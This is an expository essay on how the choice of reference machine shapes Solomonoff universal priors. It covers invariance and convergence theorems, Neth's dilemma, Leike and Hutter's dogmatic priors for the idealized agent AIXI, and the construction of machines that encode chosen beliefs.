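# Which prior beliefs can and cannot be encoded by changing the reference machine

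## What are a universal prior and its reference machine?

A universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of observations before any observations have been made. The probability of a string of zeros and ones is the chance that a general-purpose computer will produce output beginning with that string when coin flips determine each bit of its program. Strings that short programs can produce are more probable than strings that need long programs, and every pattern that some program can generate has a probability above zero. The computer is called the reference machine, and the probabilities depend on which computer is used.

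Universal priors are one answer to the old and unsettled question of where a Bayesian's prior should come from. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for the rival hypotheses (the prior) and revises them by a settled rule as data arrive. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing the prior on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print the data, but gave few rigorous results. Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the proposal mathematically rigorous (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

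### Predicting the next bit

Almost any stream of observations can be encoded as a string of zeros and ones. A forecaster sees a string x and states how probable a 0 or a 1 is next. A hypothesis is one way the data might come about, and here it amounts to a list that gives, for each finite string, the probability that the data begin with that string. Under the hypothesis that a fair coin produces each bit, every string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the hypothesis is instead that every bit is 0, every string of 0s has probability 1, and any string containing a 1 has probability 0.

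Suppose a forecaster considers only these two hypotheses, and starts 99% confident of the coin and 1% confident of the zeros. Then ten zeros arrive. The coin had a 1/1024 chance of producing them, whereas under the all-zeros hypothesis they were certain. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The products are about 0.00097 for the coin and 0.01 for the zeros, so the forecaster is now about 91% confident of the zeros. The probability that the next bit is 0 is about 0.956, most of it from the all-zeros hypothesis and the rest from the chance that the coin produces another 0.

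We can get the same number more directly by averaging the two hypotheses with their starting weights. The resulting mixture gives ten zeros a probability of about 0.01097 and eleven zeros about 0.01048, and dividing the second by the first again gives 0.956. So a forecaster with a prior M over strings need not keep track of hypotheses. Conditioning on data x means giving each continuation y the new probability M(xy)/M(x), where xy is the string x followed by y.

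Two hypotheses are too few. If the source alternates between 0 and 1, no amount of data will lead this forecaster to that conclusion. A universal prior is meant to include every hypothesis that a computer could generate, so to define one, we must first define what counts as a computer.

### Machines that run on coin flips

The standard choice is a monotone machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a computer with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape it can both read and write. The machine moves along the input and output tapes in one direction only, so it can never erase a bit it has written, and the output only grows. In the version in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026), the tapes hold only zeros and ones. No blank marks the end of a program, so the machine's own rules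 must determine when it stops reading.

When the input tape is filled with fair coin flips, a machine produces each possible output with some probability. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives two simple examples. An identity machine copies its input to its output, so each string of length n appears with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An all-zeroes machine ignores its input and prints 0 forever, so a run of zeros appears with probability 1. These machines implement the two hypotheses from the forecasting example. A hypothesis is the list of probabilities, and many different machines and programs can produce the same list.

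A universal machine can emulate every monotone machine T. It has a codeword for each T, and when its input begins with that codeword, it processes the rest of the input exactly as T would. Logicians call such a machine "universal by adjunction" because the codeword is joined to the front of the program. The length of the codeword in bits is the emulation cost of T.

The codewords must be self-delimiting, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. Otherwise the machine could not separate the codeword from the program for T that follows it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a code in which each codeword starts with a row of ones and a zero. The number of ones gives the size of a length field, which comes next and gives the length of the machine's description. The description comes last. If the length is written in ordinary binary, a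 machine with a five-bit description has a twelve-bit codeword made up of 1110, 101 (the number five), and the five bits of the description.

This code is only one possible choice. A designer can assign short and long codewords in any number of ways, and each way gives a different universal machine. A reference machine is a universal machine that someone has chosen to hold fixed.

### The probability of a string

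With a reference machine in place, the universal prior takes one line to define. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when the input tape holds fair coin flips. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs for x: those inputs that are just long enough to make the machine print x, possibly with more to follow.

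The powers of two come from the coin flips, since a particular program of n bits appears at the start of the tape only if n flips all land the right way, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose that on some machine the minimal programs for x are 00, 010 and 1110. Then M(x) is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 7/16. The input 001 also leads to x, but any tape that starts with 001 is already counted under 00. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so no two of them can begin the same tape, and their probabilities add.

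Troiani and Murfet point out that the bits after a codeword can be further instructions that fix the output, or the machine can use them as a source of randomness. In the second case, if the identity machine has a six-bit codeword, then that codeword followed by an n-bit string x is a program for x of length n + 6. So M(x) is at least 2^(−n−6), and no string has probability zero, even one with no apparent pattern.

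### Missing probability, and approximation from below

M is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, suppose a machine reads a single coin flip. On a 1 it prints ones forever, and on a 0 it prints one 0 and then stops printing. Its output begins with 0 with probability 1/2, but never begins with 00 or 01. Under an ordinary distribution, the probabilities of 00 and 01 would sum to 1/2, but here they sum to 0. M has such shortfalls because a universal machine can emulate machines that stop printing. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two ways to handle the missing probability. One is to rescale at each step so that the probabilities of the continuations sum to the probability of the string. The other is to interpret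 the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends there.

No one can compute M exactly either, but a program can approximate it. The program runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever the output of one of them reaches x, it adds 2 to the power of minus that program's length to a running total, and skips every longer program that begins with that one. For the string with probability 7/16, the total might be 1/4 after a second, 3/8 after a minute and 7/16 after a thousand years. The total never exceeds the true value and converges to it in the limit. But the person running the search can never be sure how much is left to add, since a program that has printed nothing for a thousand years may still print x. A quantity is called lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below in this way, with no guarantee of how close the approximation is.

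Here, "hypothesis" means any lower semicomputable semimeasure. Wood and colleagues show that, setting aside a technicality about the empty string, these are exactly the probability assignments that monotone machines produce from coin flips. M is itself lower semicomputable, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that its predictions are not. A prediction is a ratio, M(xy)/M(x), and a better estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio instead of raising it.

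### Complexity, dominance and log loss

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program for it on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program for it needs little more than a loop and the number one million, which fits in twenty bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. Zvonkin and Levin, in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, stress that the definition depends very strongly on the method of decoding, meaning the machine. They also prove that K, like M, cannot be computed, though K can be approximated from above and M from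 below. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but it cannot in general show that the latest one is the shortest.

A hypothesis also has a complexity K, which is the length of the shortest codeword for a machine that generates it. Hypotheses with a low K get a large share of the prior. For example, if the all-zeros machine has a twelve-bit codeword, then one tape in 4,096 begins with that codeword, and every such tape produces only zeros. So M assigns a probability of at least 1/4,096 to a run of n zeros, for any n.

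That floor is an instance of dominance. A prior dominates a hypothesis if, for some fixed positive number c, the prior gives every string at least c times the probability the hypothesis gives it. This is a strong requirement because the same c must work for strings of every length. In Young's example, the identity machine gives a run of n zeros probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the all-zeroes machine gives it probability 1. The identity machine's prior doesn't dominate the all-zeroes machine's, because 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below any fixed positive c. At a hundred zeros, it is already less than one in 10³⁰. M dominates every hypothesis, with c at least 2 to the power of minus the emulation cost.

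Dominance limits how much worse one forecaster can predict than another. The usual measure is log loss. A forecaster who gave probability q to the bit that then occurred loses −log₂ q bits, which is zero for q = 1, one bit for q = 1/2 and two bits for q = 1/4. Losses add up over time, and the total on a string x is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster's prior gave to x as a whole. Regret is the extra loss that one forecaster suffers compared with another on the same data. Suppose the data are all zeros. A forecaster who was certain of this from the start loses nothing, and one who uses the identity machine loses one bit at every step. A forecaster who uses M loses at most twelve bits over the entire infinite sequence, because M gives every string of zeros a probability of at least 2⁻¹².

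M can lose at most twelve bits in total over infinitely many forecasts. It loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability below 1/2, so this must happen fewer than twelve times. From some point on, its forecasts must be nearly perfect. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes the corresponding point about a sequence of ones, where the probability of another 1 tends to certainty as the run grows longer. The limit on total loss doesn't tell us when the errors will come, and it is weaker when the codeword is longer.

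### Two languages, two priors

The length of a hypothesis's codeword depends on the programming language. Neth considers a sequence that has so far consisted of ten zeros. One hypothesis is that the zeros will continue forever, and another is that every bit from the eleventh on will be a one. In Python, the first takes a two-line loop that prints 0. The second also needs a counter, so its program is longer, and a forecaster who favors shorter programs will expect another zero.

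But another language might lack the commands "print 0" and "print 1" and instead have *pip*, which prints 0 for the first ten steps and 1 afterwards, and *pop*, which prints 1 for the first ten steps and 0 afterwards. In this language, ten zeros followed by ones is the simple sequence, because a program can print it by repeating *pip*. To print only zeros, a program has to count, using *pip* for ten steps and *pop* from then on. Each language's commands seem to change at step eleven when described in the other language. A native user of the second language could therefore object that "print 0" acts like *pip* up to step ten and like *pop* thereafter, just as we might object that *pip* changes its output. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with the colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald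 observed so far is both green and grue.

To see how this affects the prior, suppose each language gives its simple hypothesis a three-bit codeword and the other a twelve-bit one, ignoring all further hypotheses. Both hypotheses predicted the ten zeros with certainty, so observing them doesn't change the odds.

| | Codeword for "all zeros" | Codeword for "ten zeros, then ones" | Odds on "all zeros", before and after ten zeros | Probability that bit 11 is 0 |
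|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 3 bits | 12 bits | 512 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Second language | 12 bits | 3 bits | 1 to 512 | 0.2% |

Both languages can belong to universal machines. If we take a universal machine for the first language and exchange only the two codewords, every monotone machine still has a codeword, so the result is also universal. Yet the two forecasters hold opposite expectations on identical data. If bit 11 is 0, the user of the second language has nine bits more loss than the user of the first. In this toy case the disagreement then ends, because one hypothesis has been ruled out. According to *Realism about the external world*, theorists of algorithmic information have usually treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because any two universal machines agree up to a constant factor. Nine bits is such a constant. It is small compared with a long sequence,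 but large enough to reverse the prediction for the eleventh bit.

The second forecaster looks like somebody who knows something about the source of the bits. A user of the first language would need evidence 2¹⁸ times as probable under "ten zeros, then ones" as under "all zeros" to move from odds of 512 to 1 on "all zeros" to odds of 512 to 1 against it. A trustworthy tip about the source might provide that evidence, but the bits themselves could not, because the first ten are equally probable under both hypotheses and the eleventh refutes one of them.

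*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that a designer can build a finite amount of background information into another universal computer, so that ordinary induction on the new computer is the same as induction with that information on the old one. It is less obvious whether every change of reference machine is equivalent to having seen some evidence, and whether a person could come to believe things that no choice of machine would express.

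## How much must two reference machines agree?

The nine-bit difference between the two toy languages is one case of a general limit. Universal machines are also monotone machines, so if U and V are both universal, V has a codeword for U. Let c be the length of that codeword in bits.

Then for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

To prove this, take the shortest program for x on U and put V's c-bit codeword for U in front of it. V then runs the program as U would and prints x, so V's shortest program for x is at most c bits longer than U's. U also has a codeword for V, of d bits, so U's shortest program for x is at most d bits longer than V's. K_U(x) and K_V(x) therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and d, however long or intricate x is. This is the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg (2018) writes in *Universal Prediction* that Solomonoff hinted at the theorem in 1964, that Kolmogorov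 and Gregory Chaitin stated it independently in 1965 and 1969, and that algorithmic information theory began with it.

The counterpart for universal priors is

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_U(x).

This is dominance again, with M_U as the hypothesis. V's coin flips begin with its codeword for U with probability 2^(−c). When they do, V's output begins with x with probability M_U(x). V may also produce x in other ways, which can only raise the total probability.

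Taking logarithms shows that the V forecaster's regret relative to the U forecaster is at most c bits. This bound holds for every string, whatever its length or source.

### Convergence to the truth

Suppose the data come from a computable source, meaning that a program can calculate the source's true probabilities, μ, to any precision. Then, with μ-probability 1, the forecasts of any universal prior converge to those of μ. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) calls this Solomonoff's central result.

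The proof averages the regret bound. Let c now be the emulation cost of a machine that generates the data with probabilities μ. Compared with somebody who knows μ, a forecaster who uses M has a regret of at most c bits on every string, so the average regret, weighting strings by their true probabilities, is also at most c. On any single step the average regret cannot be negative, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The averages for all the steps therefore add up to at most c with no cancelling, and infinitely many non-negative numbers with a finite sum must shrink toward zero. (Solomonoff's proof, which Sterkenburg reproduces, does the last part with a measure of distance between forecasts, the squared Hellinger distance, whose expected sum is finite.)

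A forecast that differs from the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.0288 bits to the expected loss. If c is 100, the expected number of such forecasts over the infinite future is therefore below 3,500. For another machine that needs 100 bits to emulate the first, the bound doubles to just under 7,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that the choice of machine changes the regret bound only by a constant, and that prediction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices.

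### Two hundred bits of disagreement

The constant can still be very large. Suppose U and V each have a 100-bit codeword for emulating the other, and consider two hypotheses, A and B. Let the weight of a hypothesis on a machine be the probability that the coin flips begin with a codeword for it. V can run A by reading its codeword for U and then U's codeword for A, so A's weight on V is at least 2^(−100) times its weight on U. By the same argument with U and V swapped, it is at most 2^100 times that weight. The same limits hold for B. The odds between A and B are the ratio of their weights, so the two machines' odds can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60.

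The following weights reach that limit:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2^(−101) | 2^(−101) | 1 to 1 |
| V | 2^(−1) | 2^(−201) | 2^200 to 1 |

Now suppose B is true, and each observation favors B over A by 0.1 bit on average. This happens, for example, if B assigns a probability of 68.4% to an outcome to which A assigns 50%. The V user needs about 2,000 observations, or 200 bits of evidence, just to reach even odds. After another hundred observations, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of B.

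The U user's odds are then 2^210 to 1. The two users' odds still differ by a factor of 2^200, because shared evidence multiplies both by the same number. Their forecasts agree anyway, since both users are nearly certain of B.

The number of observations needed depends on how much evidence each one provides. At 0.001 bit each, it takes 200,000, and if A and B make the same predictions about everything observed so far, no number of them is enough. Neth grants the long-run result for the sake of argument but notes, citing the philosopher Adam Elga, that it does not resolve disagreement in the short run.

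### Fixing the machines first

The constant is independent of the string only if we choose both machines before we see the string. If you and I each fix a machine first, our description lengths stay within a constant of each other on every string. Sterkenburg contrasts this with the case where I fix my machine first and you choose yours after seeing the string, which lets you make our description lengths differ by as much as you like.

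For example, let x be a record of a million coin flips. Its complexity on my machine is almost certainly about a million bits. You can pick a universal machine on which the one-bit program 0 prints x. The invariance theorem still holds, but my machine's codeword for yours must be about a million bits long, because it has to contain x. The same freedom applies to probabilities. Sterkenburg writes in the 2026 chapter that, for any one string, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to it "can be literally anything".

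For this reason, some theorists regard the complexity of a single finite string as meaningless and apply the concept only to how complexity grows along an infinite sequence. If the complexity of the first t bits grows logarithmically or linearly with t on one machine, it grows the same way on every machine.

### Sequences on which two priors never converge

Two universal priors with a fixed emulation cost can even disagree forever. Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine U there are another universal machine V and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' forecasts of the next bit never converge. (A footnote in the 2026 chapter words this as a result about every pair of universal priors, but the theorem only supplies some V for each U.)

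The proof uses a sequence that Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed in 2007. The sequence is Martin-Löf random, meaning roughly that no computable test can distinguish it from fair coin tosses. On this sequence, the probability that U gives the actual next bit stays between two fixed limits, one above 0 and one below 1. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a hypothesis that predicts correctly and with certainty at infinitely many places in the sequence, wherever the next two bits are 0 then 1. At those places, the hypothesis has given the sequence so far at least a quarter of the probability that a fair coin gives it, so the evidence hasn't discredited the hypothesis.

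Sterkenburg mixes this hypothesis into U's prior with some fixed weight. The result is also a universal prior, that of some universal machine V. At each of the special places, the added hypothesis still has a substantial share of V's weight, and it raises V's forecast above U's by at least a fixed amount. There are infinitely many such places, so the two forecasts do not converge.

This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits the total difference in log loss on every sequence, because gains and losses can cancel in that total. V has lower log loss than U at each special place and must have higher log loss elsewhere to compensate. No cancelling was possible in the convergence theorem, because there we compared M with the true probabilities and took averages.

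The sequence in this result cannot be computable, because on a computable sequence both forecasters converge to the truth and so to each other. Neth points out that Bayesian convergence theorems generally allow exceptions of probability zero. Sterkenburg observes that, according to each of two universal forecasters, their predictions will almost certainly converge, although it is not entirely clear what "almost certainly" means for semimeasures. So the exceptions seem harmless to anyone who believes the source is computable. But they show that agreement in the limit is not guaranteed on every sequence. Sterkenburg had suggested in a 2016 paper that it was, and corrected this in the thesis.

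### Neth's dilemma

Neth raises a problem that does not depend on such exotic sequences. Defenders of universal priors usually answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine by saying that all universal priors converge. When critics object that nobody can compute a universal prior, defenders usually reply that we can approximate one, for example by cutting off the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that defenders cannot use both replies, because the computable approximations need not converge.

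The convergence reply relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Suppose that every event with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under another. Then a person who holds the first prior is certain that, as data accumulate, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any event will go to zero. Universal priors meet this condition, once we rescale away their missing probability, because each is at least a fixed multiple of the other. Neth shows that computable priors need not meet it, using an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

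For any computable prior p, we can build a computable sequence that p predicts badly. The first bit is 0. Each later bit is the one that p gives the lower probability, given the bits so far, or 0 if both are equally likely under p. A program can compute these bits because p is computable. After the first bit, p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first hundred bits a probability of at most 2^(−99) and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

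Every computable prior has such a blind spot, and different priors can have different ones. Neth's example is the prior that treats each bit as a fair coin toss, for which Putnam's recipe produces a sequence of zeros. Another computable prior might give that sequence probability 1. If every bit is in fact zero, the first prior will always give the next zero a probability of 50%, while the second will give it 100%. According to a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth also cites, if some event has positive probability under one prior and zero under another, the first prior gives a positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two toward maximal disagreement.

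Neth's argument treats the method of approximation as a black box and shows only that convergence is not guaranteed. We might therefore object that a fair coin shouldn't count as an approximation to a universal prior, and that a sensible restriction on approximations might restore convergence. But any restriction that makes all acceptable approximations agree about which events have probability zero also makes them all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and a universal prior was meant to rule out none. Sterkenburg adds that the word "approximation" excludes very little, because for any computable forecasting method, we can choose a universal machine and a search limit that make the method count as an approximation to that machine's prior.

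Raising the search limit as the data come in doesn't help either. If a computable rule determines when to stop searching and issue a forecast, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody can carry out the method.

### The universal prior as an ideal

People who think of a universal prior as a norm rather than a procedure can answer the objection that its approximations don't converge. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that, although the prior is incomputable, it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, defended by the philosopher Jennifer Carr, which holds that norms of rationality can be correct even if no finite mind could satisfy them, and that real reasoners should come as close as they can. Someone who takes this view can say that convergence is a property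 of the ideal, which we can only approximate. The approximations' failure to converge would then reflect our limits and be no objection to the norm.

Neth grants that an ideal like this may have some value, but doubts that a person or an AI system could adopt an uncomputable prior. If they can only have computable priors, the choice between those priors matters in practice, and the convergence of the ideals does not settle it. Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate a universal prior is too weak. There are infinitely many universal priors to approximate, and under the theory, all are equally good choices because each eventually learns any computable pattern, but every approximation loses that property.

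I think the ideal-norm answer keeps the two replies consistent but stops them from being useful. Convergence then implies that two ideal reasoners with different machines would come to agree, but not that two actual reasoners would.

A weaker guarantee still holds, because the regret bound applies to any weighted mixture of hypotheses, computable or not, relative to each hypothesis in the mixture. If two people use computable mixtures that both include the true source, both will learn to predict well. They then share a list of hypotheses, and they need a reason to believe that the truth is on it.

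### Agents that act

The situation is worse for an agent that chooses actions as well as making forecasts. The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which give probabilities for observations and rewards depending on the actions taken. AIXI uses a universal mixture over all such environments to pick the actions with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards discounted.

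A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of how well that policy will do converges to the truth, but it may never correct a mistaken belief about an action it avoids. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states in its abstract that no invariance theorem for AIXI is known, and in its introduction that none can exist. Its main evidence is a construction called the dogmatic prior.

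The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture, a small number ε, say 0.01, and any computable policy, such as doing nothing, which is called the dogma. As long as the agent follows the dogma, a punishing environment behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. This environment is a legitimate hypothesis because a program can check whether an action conforms to the dogma and approximate the ordinary mixture from below.

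The dogmatic prior is a mixture that gives weight 1/2 to the punishing environment and weight ε/2, here 0.005, to the ordinary mixture. It is still universal because every environment keeps positive weight. As long as the agent obeys, the two components make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the 100 to 1 odds in favor of the punishing environment.

Suppose the agent has obeyed the dogma for some time, and continuing to follow it has an expected value of 0.3 under the ordinary mixture, on a scale where 1 is the maximum reward forever. The punishing environment gives the same value, so the expected value under the dogmatic prior is also 0.3. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the other component, which has a posterior weight of 1/101. The expected value of deviating is therefore less than 0.01. So the agent obeys, and it will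 keep obeying as long as the dogma's expected value under the ordinary mixture is greater than ε.

The two priors differ little as predictors. The dogmatic prior gives every history at least 0.005 times the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. Someone who used it only for prediction, with the actions given, would have a regret of less than eight bits relative to the ordinary mixture over an infinite future. By Leike and Hutter's count, the ordinary machine can emulate the dogmatic one with a program whose length is that of a description of the dogma and ε, plus a constant. For a simple dogma that is not many bits. A constant factor between the priors bounds the extra log loss, but even a small factor can change which of two actions has the higher expected value, and so change the decision.

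A dogmatic prior can also hurt AIXI in ordinary environments. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogma that gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior follows the dogma and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell doesn't affect it, and AIXI succeeds at prediction. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something.

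For agents that live for m steps, Leike and Hutter also build a machine that reads m extra random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Each action is then equally likely to have any effect, so every policy is optimal. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this construction requires every program to be longer than m bits, so the machine looks stranger the longer the agent lives.

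### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These results also affect attempts to define a good agent. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that if the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Some computable policy scores that low, and an AIXI with that policy as its dogma does too.

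We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. We can define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the scorer's prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, we can choose a prior under which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

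Pareto optimality is a criterion that doesn't use a prior, but it is independent of the reference machine only because it excludes no policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than your policy in some environment. Then the two policies act differently after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history and then rewards your policy's action with 1 forever and any other action with 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as your policy in every environment.

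Leike and Hutter chose their machines to make AIXI behave badly, and they say that such machines should count as unnatural. We can't infer from their theorems how AIXI would behave on a machine chosen for ordinary reasons. Whether there is a principled way to exclude the bad machines is a separate question. The results also don't cover every class of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, the Bayesian agent's performance converges to the best possible if the agent looks further and further ahead.

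For the full class, the remedy they discuss is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero on any reference machine. But the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap where its actions make no difference. To meet the standard, BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

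## Which priors can be produced by choosing the machine?

A 2011 theorem by Wood and colleagues states that the priors of universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all hypotheses in which every weight is positive, the weights add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate the weights from below. Leike and Hutter used this theorem to obtain a dogmatic prior without having to program a machine. They wrote down a universal mixture with the weights they wanted, and by the theorem some universal machine has that mixture as its prior.

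The exact result lets a designer choose the probabilities first and be sure that a machine exists to match them. The only exception is the empty string, which a machine always gives probability 1 and a universal mixture never does. This is more useful than knowing only that any prior of one kind is within a constant factor of any prior of the other, which is why textbooks and lecture notes had often used the two definitions interchangeably. In the two toy languages, a factor of 512 was enough to reverse the forecast for the eleventh bit.

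### From a machine to weights

Every program that makes a universal machine U print something begins with a codeword, so we can sort the coin-flip tapes by codeword. If the codeword for machine Tᵢ has ℓᵢ bits, a fraction 2^(−ℓᵢ) of all tapes begin with it. The rest of each such tape is still a series of fair flips, so Tᵢ prints a string beginning with x with its usual probability, νᵢ(x). Adding up over all the machines gives

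M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x).

This sum is a universal mixture. It includes every hypothesis, because some machine generates each one. The weights are positive, and a program can compute them from the codeword lengths. The weights add up to at most 1 because no tape begins with two different codewords.

Many machines generate the same hypothesis, so a hypothesis can appear in the sum many times. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a hypothesis can therefore be probable because it has a short description or because it has many longer ones. For example, 2²⁰ (about a million) 21-bit codewords have a combined weight of 1/2, the same as a single one-bit codeword.

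### From weights to a machine

In the other direction, we start with a list of weights and need to find codewords. This would be easy if every weight were a known power of two, since a weight of 1/8 gets a three-bit codeword. But a weight may be a number like 0.3, and we may have only a program that approximates it from below.

Wood and colleagues deal with both problems by giving each hypothesis many codewords. Suppose the program's estimates of a weight of 0.3 are 1/4, then 9/32, then 19/64. At the first estimate, the hypothesis gets a two-bit codeword, which begins 1/4 of all tapes. It gets a five-bit codeword when the estimate rises by 1/32, and a six-bit codeword when it rises by another 1/64. As the estimates approach 0.3, so does the share of tapes that begin with one of the hypothesis's codewords.

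We have to assign these codewords permanently, without knowing which lengths we will need later, and no codeword may be the beginning of another. By the Kraft–Chaitin lemma, this is always possible if the shares add up to at most 1. *The Kraft–Barmpalias–Lewis-Pye lemma revisited* (Shen, 2023) gives a short proof, which Chaitin credited to Nicholas Pippenger. We keep a list of unused strings. When a request for a k-bit codeword arrives, we use a k-bit string from the list if there is one. If not, we take the longest unused string with fewer than k bits and split it in two by adding a 0 or a 1 at the end. We keep splitting one of the halves until we have two strings of k bits, then assign one and return everything else to the list.

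For example, suppose the requests are for codewords of two, three and one bits, in that order. We split the tapes into those starting with 0 and those starting with 1, split 0 into 00 and 01, and assign 00. For the three-bit request, we split 01 and assign 010. That leaves 011 and 1, so we can assign 1 to the last request. If we had used 100 for the three-bit request, five-eighths of the tapes would still be free, but we would have no one-bit codeword left.

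The method cannot fail, because the unused strings always have different lengths. If all of them were too long for a k-bit request, their shares would be at most 2^(−k−1), 2^(−k−2) and so on, without repeats. Finitely many such shares add up to less than 2^(−k), so the new request would take the total above 1, which we assumed does not happen.

The new machine, V, reads its input until it recognizes a codeword, then runs a machine for the corresponding hypothesis on the rest of the input. V's prior is the mixture we started with.

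We still need to check that V is universal. V can run some machine for every hypothesis, but a universal machine must have a codeword for every machine. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed that the original proof overlooked this difference. Sterkenburg also shows that every hypothesis, even a universal prior, comes from some machine that is not universal, so covering every hypothesis does not guarantee that V is universal. We can fix the proof by choosing any universal machine U. Its prior is one of the hypotheses on the list, so we can have V run U itself for that hypothesis. V can then emulate any machine by reading V's codeword for U followed by U's codeword for that machine.

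### A machine with a favored predictor

We can build in a single belief without any of this bookkeeping. Choose a universal machine U and a favored predictor, which can be any hypothesis ν. Let V read seven bits. If all seven are zero, V runs U on the rest of the tape. Otherwise, it runs a machine for ν on the rest. One tape in 128 begins with seven zeros, so

M_V(x) = (1/128) M_U(x) + (127/128) ν(x).

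V is universal, because seven zeros followed by U's codeword for a machine is a codeword for that machine on V. The favored predictor has a weight of 127/128 (about 99.2%), plus the small weight it gets as one of U's hypotheses. Every other hypothesis takes at most seven more bits to encode on V than on U.

Suppose the favored predictor is a fair coin, and U has the codewords from the earlier examples, twelve bits for the all-zeros machine and six for the identity machine. On V, the all-zeros machine has a nineteen-bit codeword, so a V user starts nearly certain that the bits are random. Each zero that arrives then doubles the odds in favor of "all zeros". Leaving other hypotheses aside, the odds are even after nineteen zeros and about 1,000 to 1 in favor of "all zeros" after twenty-nine. A U user would reach even odds after six zeros.

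A favored predictor that makes definite predictions can fail sooner. If it predicts that the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and the data begin with 00, its weight drops to zero. M_V is then exactly 1/128 of M_U on every string that begins with 00. This factor cancels when we divide to get a forecast, so the V user's forecasts match the U user's from then on. The V user's total loss stays exactly seven bits higher than the U user's.

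Nothing in the construction depends on the number seven. If V reads k bits, the favored predictor's weight is at least 1 − 2^(−k):

| Bits V reads | Minimum weight of the favored predictor | Extra cost of other hypotheses | Maximum regret relative to the favored predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 7 | 99.2% | 7 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 20 bits | 0.0000014 bits |

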